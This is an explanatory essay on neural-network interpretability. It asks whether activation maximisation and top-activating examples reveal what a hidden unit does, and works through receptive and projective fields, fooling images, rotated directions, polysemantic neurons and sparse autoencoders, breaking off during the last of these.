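# Does a hidden unit's preferred input show what a neural network uses the unit for?

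## Hidden units, outputs and the search for a preferred input

A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a passage of text, into an output, such as the name of an object or a guess at the next word. In between, it computes thousands or millions of intermediate quantities, and nobody assigns them meanings in advance. Interpretability researchers try to work out what these quantities do. One of their older methods comes from neuroscience. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2019) traces it to the 1950s, when Hubel and Wiesel showed a cat a range of images while recording from its visual cortex, and found a cell that fired strongly for edges at one orientation. Neuroscientists call an image that makes a cell fire strongly the cell's preferred stimulus.

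The counterpart for artificial networks is activation maximisation, a search for the input that makes a chosen part of the network respond most strongly. Researchers disagree about when this input shows what the part is for, and much depends on whether the part is an output of the network or something inside it.

### The parts of a network

A network is a chain of functions. The first layer takes the input x and computes a list of numbers from it, the second layer computes a new list from the first, and so on until the last layer produces the output. Most of these numbers come from neurons. A neuron multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds up the results together with a constant called the bias, and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which keeps positive sums and replaces negative ones with zero:

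h = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

A neuron's activation is its value h on a particular input. Suppose a neuron has two inputs, with weights 3 and −1, and a bias of −1. On the input (2, 1), its sum is 6 − 1 − 1 = 4, so its activation is also 4. On (0, 1), the sum is −2 and the activation is zero. Training sets the weights and biases, which then stay fixed.

Convolutional networks, the classic design for images, apply the same weights at every position in an image. The neurons that share one set of weights form a channel, and researchers often study the channel's total activation across all positions. They can also study a direction, which is a weighted combination of the activations in a layer. For each input, the activations of a 500-neuron layer are the coordinates of a point in a 500-dimensional activation space, and the weighted combination measures how far that point lies along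 one line through the space. A single neuron is the special case in which one weight in the combination is 1 and the rest are 0. The word "unit" covers neurons, channels and directions.

A hidden unit lies between a network's input and output. An output unit gives a score for one possible answer. This raw score is called a logit. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each one and dividing each result by the sum of the results. Training raises the "goldfish" score on pictures that people have labelled as goldfish, so the labels give that output unit its meaning, but hidden units have no labels to do this.

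### Climbing towards a stronger response

Activation maximisation treats the trained network as fixed and the input as the thing to adjust. In its usual form the objective is

x* = argmax over x of ( a(x) − λR(x) )

where a(x) is the unit's activation on input x, R(x) is a penalty for some unwanted property of the input, and λ sets how much the penalty counts. The search usually starts from random noise. The network processes the noise, and backpropagation, the procedure that also drives training, gives the gradient: how much the objective would rise or fall if each pixel became slightly brighter or darker. The search moves every pixel a small step in the direction that raises the objective, then repeats the calculation on the altered image, often for a thousand steps or more.

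Without a penalty, the two-input neuron's sum rises fastest in the direction (3, −1) wherever the search is, so the input and the activation keep growing for ever. Now let R be the sum of the squared inputs and let λ be ½. The gradient becomes (3 − x₁, −1 − x₂). From a random start at (0.2, 0.4), steps of half the gradient lead to (1.6, −0.3), then to (2.3, −0.65), and eventually to (3, −1), where the sum is 9. This end point matches the neuron's weights. Erhan, Bengio and colleagues introduced the method in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network* (2009) and pointed out that, in general, a first-layer unit's preferred input under a fixed size limit is proportional to its weights. The search is therefore unnecessary for such a unit, but it is useful in deeper layers, where the response is a complicated function of the pixels.

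In the example, the sum at the starting point is −0.8, so the ReLU's output and gradient are both zero, and a gradient-based search on the final activation would never leave that point. Erhan and colleagues maximised the sum before the nonlinearity, which avoids this problem.

### What the constraints do

In an image classifier, the search without R tends to produce an image that people cannot interpret. In an example from Nguyen and colleagues, the search for the "bell pepper" output of CaffeNet, an early image classifier, produced an image that the network classified as a bell pepper but that looks like coloured static to a human. CaffeNet takes images of 227 by 227 pixels in three colours, so the search adjusts more than 150,000 numbers. Natural photographs make up a tiny part of the possible combinations, and the objective without R does not favour them. The same kind of ascent, started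 from a real photograph, produces adversarial examples, such as a barely altered photograph of a school bus that a network labels "ostrich".

The fine-grained texture of these images has another cause, which researchers only partly understand. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (*Feature Visualization*, 2017) point to layers that shrink the image by skipping or pooling positions. The gradient picks up a checkerboard pattern as it passes back through these layers, and repeated steps add that pattern to the image.

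One remedy discourages roughness, either through a penalty R that adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels or by blurring the image slightly at every step. This suppresses static, but also sharp edges to which the unit may really respond. Another remedy shifts, rotates or rescales the image at random before each step. A pattern that depends on the exact position of every pixel loses its effect after a small shift, while a larger shape keeps its effect. Olah and colleagues shifted their images by up to 16 pixels, changed the scale by up to 5 per cent and rotated by up to 5 degrees, then shifted again.

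A stronger constraint limits the search to images that a second network can generate. In *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks* (2016), Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues used a generator that turns a code of 4,096 numbers into a picture resembling the photographs in ImageNet, a large labelled collection. Their search adjusts the code rather than the pixels. The results look almost photographic, but Olah and colleagues warn that it may be unclear which parts of such a picture come from the network under study and which from the generator. Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues offer evidence that the overall layout of objects does not come from the generator. However, they chose their search settings for image quality, and they found no correlation between how strongly an image excited a neuron and how recognisable it was. The researchers therefore added legibility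 to the search, and a clear picture does not indicate an especially strong response. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) also notes that hand-designed penalties may introduce biases from outside the model.

### More than one preferred input

Gradient ascent stops at a local optimum, where any small change to the input lowers the unit's activation, though a very different input may activate it more strongly. Erhan and colleagues tested for this by starting the search from nine different random images per unit, and to their surprise most starts led to roughly the same pattern. But their images were small, either handwritten digits of 28 by 28 pixels or patches of natural scenes of 12 by 12. When they tried patches of 20 by 20, different starts no longer led to the same pattern.

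Similar results from different starting images are weak evidence that a unit has only one preference. Nguyen and colleagues observe that in larger networks too, searches from different random images often end at similar pictures, yet a face-detecting unit in CaffeNet responds to both human and lion faces. Olah and colleagues generated several images at once and added a reward for differences between them. In one channel of GoogLeNet, a 22-layer image classifier, a single search produced what looked like the top of a dog's head, including the eyes. The varied set included images without eyes and with edges curving the other way, which suggested that the channel responds mostly to fur texture rather than to dogs' heads, as the first image alone would have implied. Its responses to real images broadly supported this, and they included a response to a spoon of similar texture and colour. However,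 rewarding variety can also force irrelevant details into the pictures.

### Choosing examples instead of making them

The spoon was found by a simpler method, in which researchers run a collection of real inputs through the network, record the unit's activation on each, and keep the inputs with the highest activations. These top-activating examples need no penalty and contain no artefacts of the search. Researchers can also use the same records to look at inputs that activate the unit moderately or weakly.

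Things occur together in real images, so a channel's top images may not show which of them excites it. If every top image shows a dog with a tennis ball, an example from the textbook chapter *Learned Features*, the channel could be responding to the dog, the ball or the pair. Synthesis can help here, because the search adds whatever raises the activation. Nguyen and colleagues found grass in the image they synthesised for CaffeNet's "lawn mower" output, and took this as a sign that grass contributes to the score. The inference would be stronger if their generator had not itself learned from ordinary photographs. Synthetic images can also push a unit's activation far beyond its usual range. *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (Bladon and Bent, 2026) applied the search to a model that predicts human brain activity, and the optimised images produced about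 four times as much predicted activity in the face area as a natural photograph of a face.

Researchers studying language models mostly use top-activating examples, because text consists of separate tokens (words or pieces of words) and gradient ascent can't change a token slightly. Goel, Kauvar and Turner, writing for Anthropic's interpretability team in 2026, say the standard way to characterise a feature is to look at the snippets that activate it most strongly. These features are mostly directions found by a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a layer's activations as a few active components.

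Since there can be millions of such features, another language model usually writes the labels. In 2023 OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* did this for all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2, an early language model. GPT-4 was given excerpts on which a neuron was active and wrote a description, then tried to predict the neuron's activations from the description alone. The description's score measured how well the predicted activations matched the real ones. Just over 1,000 neurons had descriptions that scored at least 0.8, and the vast majority scored poorly. Current practice follows the same outline. In *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026), GPT-4o is given ten tokens with the highest activations of a feature and fifteen with none, each with five tokens of context on either side, and must state the pattern concisely.

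The choice of examples affects the label. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) recorded activations over ten million tokens and varied which passages the labelling model saw. Labels based only on the top examples were often concise and accurate for those examples but missed the rest of the activation range. Labels based on an even sample of strong and weak activations were sometimes too vague to be useful. Some researchers therefore make only modest claims for their labels. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) treats them as "brief interpretability anchors" rather than definitive names.

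### From a first-order account to two questions

When activation maximisation was proposed, researchers could display the weights of a network's first layer as pictures but had few ways to examine higher layers. Erhan and colleagues, who proposed the method, argued cautiously that the pattern a unit responds to most "could be a good first-order representation of what a unit is doing". To support this, they fed each unit's preferred pattern to the other units and found that the patterns were mostly specific to the units they were generated for. This tested only how units respond to inputs. The networks used for their published images were trained without labels, so they had no class scores that a hidden unit could raise or lower.

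Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, moved the search to the outputs of a classifier with 1,000 ImageNet categories. Because the classifier was trained with labels, they already knew which output corresponded to which category. Earlier work on a network trained without labels had needed a separate set of annotated images to find the neuron that corresponded to a class. Simonyan and colleagues maximised a category's logit rather than its probability, because a search can raise the probability merely by lowering the scores of the other categories. They also subtracted a penalty on the squared norm of the image.

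Researchers then returned to hidden units. *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (2015) introduced a tool for visualising features at every layer, with new constraints that made the pictures more recognisable. In 2017, Olah and colleagues published images for all the channels of GoogLeNet. They said the pictures showed what parts of a network are looking for, but that visualisation alone would never give a completely satisfactory understanding. Researchers still use the basic method. In *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025), Zhu and Cangelosi applied it to hidden channels in both convolutional networks and vision transformers, a newer design.

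"What a unit is doing" can mean what excites the unit or what the network uses its activity for. The objective directly concerns only what excites the unit, because a(x) depends only on the layers between the input and the unit. *What is Missing?* (2026) describes feature visualisation in causal terms, as reducing the whole model to a single path from the input to the chosen neuron. Replacing every later layer would not change the image the search returns, provided the penalty and starting noise stayed the same.

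A unit's preferred input can still be evidence of what the network uses the unit for. Training adjusts the layers on both sides of a unit to reduce the same errors, so a unit that responds to wheels in a vehicle classifier probably plays some part in recognising vehicles. But the same response can serve different purposes. In OpenAI's example, a neuron that activates on full stops might indicate that the next word should start with a capital letter, or it might advance a count of sentences. The examples that activate it most strongly would look the same in both cases.

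*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) sets two tests for a claim that a neuron represents a concept. The first checks whether the neuron activates on all and only the texts that refer to the concept. The second intervenes on the neuron to find out whether the concept affects the model's behaviour through it. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, argue that the prevailing way of labelling features addresses only when a feature activates. Such a label can describe the activating text accurately without showing how the model's computation would change if someone switched the feature off.

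## How maximising an output differs from maximising a hidden unit

The labels already give a classifier's "goldfish" output its meaning, so the search only has to show what sort of image earns a high score. With a hidden unit, researchers would like the search to supply the meaning as well, and there is a simple argument that it cannot do this alone:

1. The labels and the training loss fix which answer each output unit stands for.
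2. No label fixes what a hidden unit stands for.
3. A hidden unit affects the network's behaviour only through the weights that come after it.
4. Activation maximisation never consults those weights.

It follows that a hidden unit's preferred input, taken alone, does not settle what the network uses the unit for.

The training loss is the measure of error that training reduces. In a classifier, it is high when the network gives a low probability to the labelled category. If someone swaps the "goldfish" and "starfish" outputs, along with their incoming weights, photographs of goldfish raise the starfish score and the loss goes up. But swapping two hidden neurons in the same layer, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, leaves every output the same. The loss does not fix the scale of a hidden activation either. Doubling a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and bias doubles its activation,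 and halving its outgoing weights cancels the change.

In some designs, such as transformers, the network multiplies activations by one another as well as by weights, so "the weights that come after a unit" has to cover all of the later computation.

### Two networks that add

A small example shows how much can depend on the later weights. Two networks each take two inputs between 0 and 1, and each has two hidden neurons without biases:

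Network A: h₁ = ReLU(x₁), h₂ = ReLU(x₂), y = h₁ + h₂

Network B: g₁ = ReLU(2x₁ + x₂), g₂ = ReLU(x₁), y = g₁ − g₂

The inputs are never negative, so the ReLUs leave every sum unchanged. Network A computes x₁ + x₂. Network B computes (2x₁ + x₂) − x₁, which is also x₁ + x₂, so comparing inputs and outputs cannot distinguish the two networks.

The units h₁ and g₂ both equal x₁, so they have the same top-activating examples in any dataset. If the search subtracts half the sum of the squared inputs, as in the earlier worked example, it ends at (1, 0) for both. On that input, network A has h₁ = 1 and h₂ = 0, so y is 1, and removing h₁ lowers y to 0. Network B has g₁ = 2 and g₂ = 1, so y is again 1, but removing g₂ raises y to 2. Network A uses h₁ to include the first input in the sum, while network B uses g₂ to correct g₁, which counts the first input twice.

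If we add a third neuron, u = ReLU(x₁), to network A and give it an outgoing weight of zero, it responds exactly as h₁ and g₂ do, but removing it does not change the network's output.

| Unit | Activation | Outgoing weight | y at (1, 0) | y at (1, 0) without the unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h₁ in network A | x₁ | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| g₂ in network B | x₁ | −1 | 1 | 2 |
| u, added to network A | x₁ | 0 | 1 | 1 |

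In *The Linear Centroids Hypothesis*, Walker, Humayun and colleagues (2026) prove something similar for ReLU networks in general. They count a characteristic of the input as a feature of the network only if the network both extracts it and lets it influence the output. They call a feature spurious if the network extracts it but never uses it. They prove that to represent two kinds of input as distinct features, such as images with and without whiskers, a network must separate them in its activations at some layer, but that this separation is not enough. A later layer might have only zero weights, or biases so negative that its ReLUs output zero for both kinds. This shows that unused features are possible but not how common they are, and a trained network with a whole layer of zeros would be useless.

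A real hidden unit usually affects many outputs. *Localizing predictive concepts encoded in neural representations via hierarchical testing* (2026) describes each unit by its activation, which gives one score per input, and by its relevance, which gives a separate score for each class because it also depends on how later layers use the unit. A unit's effects on different outputs can have opposite signs. *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (2026) describes a neuron in a small digit classifier whose net effect is large and positive on the score for 9 in one case, and large and negative on the score for 8 in another.

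### Receptive and projective fields

Neuroscientists ran into the same difficulty in the 1980s, with a network small enough to inspect by hand. Lehky and Sejnowski trained it to work out a surface's curvature from its shading (*Network model of shape-from-shading*, 1988). They had already described the work at greater length in a text for a computational neuroscience course (*Neural Network Models of Visual Processing*, 1987).

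The training set was 2,000 artificial images of smooth, matte surfaces lit from various directions. At any point, such a surface curves most along one line and least along another at right angles to it. The network was trained to output both curvatures and the direction of the greater one. It had 122 input units, modelled on retinal cells that compare a spot with its surroundings, then 27 hidden units and 24 outputs. After about 40,000 image presentations, the outputs had an average correlation of 0.9 with the correct values.

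Most of the hidden units had developed oriented receptive fields, so a bar of light at the right angle and position would tend to activate them. Cells in the visual cortex have similar fields, and neuroscientists commonly took those cells to be edge or bar detectors. But the researchers had kept sharp boundaries out of the training images, so the network could not have learned to use these units to find edges.

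The connections from the hidden units to the outputs suggested a different interpretation. Some units sent signals that depended on the direction of greatest curvature and hardly at all on its size. Others distinguished convex surfaces from concave ones, almost regardless of direction. The few units with circular receptive fields seemed to carry information about the ratio of the two curvatures. Sejnowski and Lehky concluded that the function of a hidden cell "was only revealed when its outputs were examined".

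They called a unit's outgoing connections its projective field, by analogy with the receptive field, which is the pattern of inputs that drives the unit. Activation maximisation explores the receptive field. Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, apply both terms to modern image classifiers. They define a unit's contribution as the combination of the two fields, and point out that a highly active unit may be lowering an output.

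The output units of the curvature network also responded to bars of light. Every one was tuned to orientation, and a bar that was too long inhibited the response, as it does in some cortical cells. Anyone who had only these recordings could reasonably have called the outputs bar detectors too. Sejnowski and Lehky knew that the outputs represented curvature because they had trained them to. This supports the contrast between outputs and hidden units, but the difference lies in what the researcher knows beforehand, since an output's response is no easier to interpret than a hidden unit's.

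Sejnowski and Lehky could work out a hidden unit's function from its outgoing weights because they had chosen what each output stood for, and every hidden unit connected directly to the outputs. In a deep network, most outgoing weights lead to other hidden units whose functions are also unknown. Those weights may reveal little, so researchers have to measure the unit's effect on the final output instead. Even in their small network, Sejnowski and Lehky suspected that some units worked in combinations that they would miss by inspecting single units.

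### How training links the two sides

The two-network example sets the later weights by hand, as if they could take any values. But training sets them together with the earlier weights, which is the best reason to think that a unit's preferred input is some evidence of what the network uses the unit for.

Take a hidden neuron h with an incoming weight w from input x and an outgoing weight v to the output y. Let L be the loss. When the neuron is active, backpropagation gives

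∂L/∂w = (∂L/∂y) · v · x

∂L/∂v = (∂L/∂y) · h

The outgoing weight v appears in the gradient for the incoming weight, and the activation h appears in the gradient for the outgoing weight. The incoming and outgoing weights therefore each affect how training changes the other.

Suppose the three units above receive the input (1, 0), where y is 1, and the correct answer is 1.2. With half the squared error as the loss, ∂L/∂y is −0.2. Suppose also that each update subtracts a tenth of the gradient from the weights. The weight from x₁ to h₁ then rises from 1 to 1.02, because a stronger h₁ raises the output, while the weight from x₁ to g₂ falls from 1 to 0.98, because a weaker g₂ also raises it. The incoming weight of u stays at 1, but its outgoing weight moves from 0 to 0.02, so u starts to affect the output. Over millions of updates, a unit's incoming weights come to reflect the effects the unit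 had during training.

This link is limited, because if the correct answer is always x₁ + x₂, both networks make no errors, every gradient is zero, and training on this loss would leave either network unchanged. Something else has to favour one over the other, such as the penalty that many training procedures add on the sum of the squared weights. That sum is 4 for network A and 8 for network B, so the penalty would favour A, the simpler arrangement. This makes units like g₂ less likely in this case but doesn't rule them out, and larger networks may well need units that subtract.

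The curvature network offers some evidence on how closely the two sides match in practice. Sejnowski and Lehky trained it many times from different random weights and always found the same three types of unit. About 20 hidden units were enough for the best performance. The surplus units developed no pattern of connections and could be removed without any loss, so they did not look like detectors, unlike the idle unit u in the example. The shape of a unit's receptive field partly indicated what the unit did. Units with circular fields carried information about the ratio of the curvatures, but a unit with an oriented field could either signal direction or separate convex from concave.

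A preferred input can narrow down the possible uses of a hidden unit. How far it narrows them depends on the network, and the researchers could only discover the pattern in this network by examining both sides.

### High scores for unrecognisable images

An output's label fixes which category it stands for, but the output's preferred input may not look like a member of that category. The static that CaffeNet classified as a bell pepper is one example.

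Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, looked for images that people cannot recognise but that a classifier labels with high confidence. Most of their experiments used an evolutionary search, which needs no gradient. The search kept the best image so far for each category, altered one at random, and replaced the best image in any category where the altered one received a higher probability. One version changed pixels independently. Another changed a small formula that computes each pixel's colour from its position, which tends to produce symmetrical and repeating patterns.

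For each digit from 0 to 9, fewer than 50 rounds of independent pixel changes produced static that a network trained to read handwritten digits classified as that digit with at least 99.99 per cent confidence. AlexNet, a 2012 classifier trained on the thousand ImageNet categories, was harder to fool in this way. After 20,000 rounds, the median confidence over the categories was about 22 per cent, though 45 categories had an image that scored at least 99 per cent. The patterned images reached a median of 88 per cent after 5,000 rounds, similar to the network's confidence on natural images.

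Many of the patterned images make some sense to a viewer who knows the category. The one for "starfish" has the orange of a starfish and the blue of water, and the one for "baseball" has red stitching on white. The search needed to produce only features that distinguish a category from the other 999, not a whole starfish. Many images repeated the same element, and when the researchers deleted some of the copies, the network's confidence often dropped a little. They inferred that such networks tend to learn parts and textures rather than the overall structure of objects.

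Gradient-based searches give similar results, such as several pieces of bell pepper scattered across one picture. In their 2019 survey, however, Nguyen and colleagues allow that the search may partly cause the scattering. When it changes an image pixel by pixel, adding another patch of shiny green skin is easier than assembling one complete pepper. Scattered parts are therefore uncertain evidence that the network has learned nothing about whole peppers. The deletion test is better evidence for the narrower claim that additional copies raise the network's confidence.

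The 2014 experiments tried to fix this problem on digits by training networks to put the fooling images in a category of their own. The retrained networks learned to recognise the old fooling images, but the search found new ones, even after many rounds of retraining. Some fooling images received at least 99.99 per cent confidence from two networks with different designs, so their effect did not depend on a single set of weights. Others fooled only the network used to produce them.

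These results weaken the idea that outputs are the easy case for activation maximisation. Still, an output has a label to compare an odd picture with, and a hidden unit does not. If the best "starfish" image is a pattern of orange and blue, the output is still the starfish score, and the picture shows a gap between what people meant by the label and what the network learned. If the search finds the same pattern for a hidden unit, the network may use the unit to detect orange against blue, or the unit may serve some other purpose and the search may have found an unusual way to excite it.

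### Scores and probabilities

An output also has two quantities to maximise, the logit and the probability, and the resulting images can differ. Suppose a classifier has outputs for "hartebeest", "impala" (another antelope) and "goldfish". One image gives them logits of 12, 13 and 0, and another gives them 6, 0 and 0. The first image has the higher hartebeest logit, but softmax gives it a hartebeest probability of only 27 per cent because its impala logit is higher still. The second image has a hartebeest probability of over 99 per cent. A search would therefore favour the first image if it maximised the logit and the second if it maximised the probability.

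According to the 2019 survey, maximising the hartebeest logit is likely to produce an image that also strongly activates the output for impala, another antelope. The image may then fail to show what is distinctive about a hartebeest. The survey therefore recommends maximising the probability or its logarithm when a researcher wants an image that activates only one output.

Simonyan and colleagues, who had chosen the logit to keep the search from merely suppressing the competing scores, also tried maximising the probability. They found the images visually less striking and took this to confirm their worry. The gradient of the log-probability shows what is at stake. With S for a logit, p for a probability, c for the chosen category and k running over all the categories, it is

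∇ log p_c = ∇S_c − Σ_k p_k ∇S_k

The search moves towards whatever raises the chosen logit relative to an average of all the logits, weighted by their current probabilities, so lowering a strong competitor also counts as progress. The formula also shows a drawback of maximising the logit itself. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged, and the usual training loss for classifiers depends only on the probability of the labelled category, so training constrains only the differences between logits. If some pattern in an image raises all thousand logits equally, removing that effect would not lower the loss, and a search on the goldfish logit may exploit the pattern even though it has nothing to do with goldfish.

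Another possible reason that a search on probability produces poor images is that the softmax makes the search harder, as Olah and colleagues suggest in *Feature Visualization*. The gradient of p_c is p_c times the expression above, so it is very small when the category starts with a probability of one in a thousand. They also tried a reformulation that is generally easier to optimise and saw no improvement over the raw probabilities. That counts somewhat against their suggestion, but the observation was informal, and they leave the question open. They add that a strong constraint, such as a generator of realistic images, fixes the problem whatever its cause.

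Maximising a logit leaves out one known formula, which converts logits to probabilities, just as maximising a hidden unit leaves out the later layers. A researcher can include the formula by maximising the probability instead. But a hidden unit may be followed by dozens of layers, and a search that included all of them would be maximising an output instead of the unit.

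## Which neurons or directions count as units

A researcher using activation maximisation first has to choose what to maximise. For a classifier's outputs the choice is fairly simple, because each output has its own label. In a hidden layer of 500 neurons, the researcher can maximise any single neuron or any of an unlimited number of directions. Several experiments suggest that the readability of a preferred input is a poor guide to whether the network uses that neuron or direction.

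### Random directions

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, compared single neurons with random directions. For a layer with activations φ(x), they looked for

x′ = argmax over x in I of ⟨φ(x), v⟩

where I is a set of real images that played no part in training, v is a direction, and the angle brackets stand for the weighted combination of the activations with v as the weights. For a random direction, v consists of random numbers, so x′ is the preferred input of a mixture of every neuron in the layer.

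Szegedy and colleagues compared the top images for individual neurons with the top images for random directions, first on handwritten digits from the MNIST test set and then on AlexNet with ImageNet's validation images. In both cases, the top images for a random direction seemed to have as much in common as those for a neuron. In the digit network, one neuron's top images were digits with a rounded stroke at the bottom, such as 0, 5 and 6. One random direction's top images were all 2s with a loop at the lower left. Szegedy and colleagues concluded that individual neurons are no better than random directions for studying what a layer represents.

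This evidence is thin, because it rests on a resemblance judged by eye from a few rows of images, without any measurement. A trained network also gives similar activations to similar images, so the images furthest along any line through the activation space are likely to come from one or two neighbouring groups. Even a direction that the later layers ignored could therefore produce a row of 2s. The experiment shows that a coherent set of top images is no reason to prefer a neuron to a random direction, but it doesn't show that neurons are arbitrary.

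Researchers still describe neurons by inspection. In *Fantastic Features and Where to Find Them*, Ramtoula, Lajoie and colleagues (2025) generated preferred images for randomly chosen neurons in five vision transformers trained in different ways. In the later layers, they saw mostly textures for three models, recognisable things for the fourth and complex abstract shapes for the fifth. They used the images to compare the models, but images for random directions might have shown the same differences.

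### When a rotation changes the network

Whether neurons deserve special treatment depends partly on the network's design. Suppose a layer has activations h = (5, 10) and the next step multiplies them by the weights (1, 1) and adds, which gives 15. Now rotate the activations with the matrix

Q = [0.6, −0.8; 0.8, 0.6]

where the semicolon separates the rows. The activations become (−5, 10). The same rotation turns the weights into (−0.2, 1.4), and the result is (−0.2)(−5) + (1.4)(10) = 15, as before. This works for any rotation Q and any next step that only multiplies by a weight matrix W, because rotating and then rotating back changes nothing:

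(WQᵀ)(Qh) = W(QᵀQ)h = Wh

If the step that produces h is also linear, its weights can absorb Q. The resulting network has the same architecture and gives the same output on every input, but it has different neurons, each with its own preferred input. The outputs and the loss are the same with either set of neurons, so they give no reason to treat one set, rather than the other, as the network's own.

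A ReLU breaks this symmetry. Suppose 5 and 10 are the sums that two neurons compute before the ReLU. Both are positive, so the ReLU doesn't change them and the output is 15. In the rotated network the sums are −5 and 10, the ReLU replaces −5 with zero, and the output is 14. Reordering the neurons or rescaling them by positive factors can still leave the function unchanged, but a general rotation cannot. The network applies the ReLU to each neuron separately, which is some reason to count single neurons as units. But even if a neuron is a real step in the calculation, its preferred input may be a poor description of what that step achieves.

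In some layers, there is little reason to treat individual coordinates as units. One example is a transformer's residual stream, a running total to which each block of the network adds its results. The blocks read from the stream through weight matrices, so if the stream were rotated, the matrices could be adjusted to compensate, apart from some complications in the steps that normalise the stream's size. Researchers who study the stream therefore have to find meaningful directions in some other way.

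### Counting concept detectors

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, replaced the judgement by eye with a measurement. They assembled a dataset called Broden, with labels for 1,197 concepts ranging from colours and textures to objects and scenes. Most of the labels mark the exact pixels that a concept covers. For each unit, they found the activation level that it exceeds at only 0.5 per cent of positions across the dataset, and marked the areas above that level in each image. They then compared these areas with the areas that each concept covers:

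IoU = (pixels in both areas) / (pixels in at least one area)

A unit counted as a detector for its best-matching concept if the overlap between their areas, divided by the total area they covered together, was above 0.04, with both quantities summed over the whole dataset. This threshold is lenient. If a unit's area covers 100 pixels and a concept covers 200, an overlap of 12 pixels is enough, because together they cover 288 pixels and 12/288 is about 0.042.

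In "Network Dissection" (2017), Bau and colleagues counted how many different concepts at least one unit detected among the 256 units in the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained to recognise scenes. They then rotated the layer's activations at random and counted again, and the number fell by 80 per cent. If most directions matched some readable concept, the rotation would have changed which concepts were detected but not how many. They also tried partial rotations between the original axes and the rotated ones, and the number fell as the rotation grew.

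Szegedy and colleagues found no difference between neurons and random directions, but their test was easier to pass than the one Bau and colleagues used. A viewer only had to see something in common among a few images, whereas Bau and colleagues required a unit to match a named concept at particular positions across the whole Broden dataset. Their test could miss a rotated unit that responds consistently to something Broden has no label for. But people chose the labels without reference to this network, and its neurons matched about five times as many of them as the rotated units did. Most likely, training aligned some neurons with concepts that people also use.

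Human raters also found many of these neurons readable. In *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017), raters accepted a human-written description for 194 of the layer's 256 units, and 114 of those descriptions were of objects. Bau and colleagues found that raters accepted 71 per cent of the automatic labels for these units, compared with 91 per cent of the human-written descriptions in a second check. For one unit in an earlier layer, people wrote "windows" where the automatic label was "chequered".

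Neurons are therefore better candidates for units than random directions, at least in this network. But the rotation experiment shows that a network does not need readable units to perform well. The rest of the network can undo the rotation, so the rotated version classifies every image exactly as the original does, even though it has only a fifth as many concept detectors.

### Neurons that respond to several things

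Many neurons, especially in language models, are polysemantic, meaning they respond strongly to several unrelated things. One explanation is superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction.

Take a layer with two neurons and three features. Wheels produce the activations (1, 0), fur produces (0, 1) and printed text produces (0.6, 0.8). The first neuron responds to wheels and text, and the second responds to fur and text. The later layers can still tell the three apart by measuring how far the activations lie along each feature's direction and ignoring any reading of 0.8 or less:

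| Image contains | Activations | Wheel reading | Fur reading | Text reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wheels | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Fur | (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Text | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Wheels and fur | (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1.4 |

Each feature on its own gives only one reading above 0.8. When wheels and fur appear together, the text reading is also high even though there is no text, so the arrangement suits features that rarely occur together. In such a layer, a neuron's preferred input may accurately show what activates it, but the neuron is the wrong unit to examine because the later layers use the three directions.

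Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, produced this kind of mixture in a real language model. They trained a five-layer transformer on simple children's stories. In each feed-forward layer, which processes each token separately, at most 8 of the 8,192 neurons can be active at a time. They then trained a layer of 1,024 neurons, with no such limit, to reproduce the outputs of one of these sparse layers. About 150 sparse neurons accounted for 80 per cent of the activity associated with a typical neuron in the smaller layer. One neuron in the smaller layer combined the roles of four unrelated sparse neurons, which activate on "own", "they", "together" and "upon".

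The smaller layer had to imitate a sparse one, so the experiment shows how compression can create polysemantic neurons, but not how they usually arise. Polysemanticity may also have causes other than superposition. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) point out in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* that a neuron can become polysemantic by accident, even in an untrained network.

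### Sparse autoencoder features as replacement units

If the meaningful directions don't line up with the neurons, researchers need a way to find them. A sparse autoencoder takes a layer's activations h and computes

f = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec f + b_dec

The list f contains the activations of the autoencoder's features. There are usually many more features than neurons, and the function σ helps to keep most of them at zero. Each column of W_dec is a direction in the layer's activation space, and the rebuilt activations ĥ are a constant plus a weighted sum of the directions of the active features. Training minimises

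‖h − ĥ‖² + λS(f)

where S(f) is a penalty for using many features at once. In the example with two neurons, an ideal autoencoder would learn separate directions for wheels, fur and text. The top-activating examples of its text feature would then contain text and nothing else in common.

In this standard form, the loss includes nothing from the layers after h. Activation maximisation does not use those layers either, so combining the two methods still leaves them out.

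Some researchers hoped that a large enough autoencoder would find the network's true features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether an autoencoder's features form a unique and complete set, and whether individual features can be divided further. They compared eight autoencoders for the same layer of GPT-2 Small, with 768 to 98,304 features each, and two for Gemma 2 2B, a larger language model.

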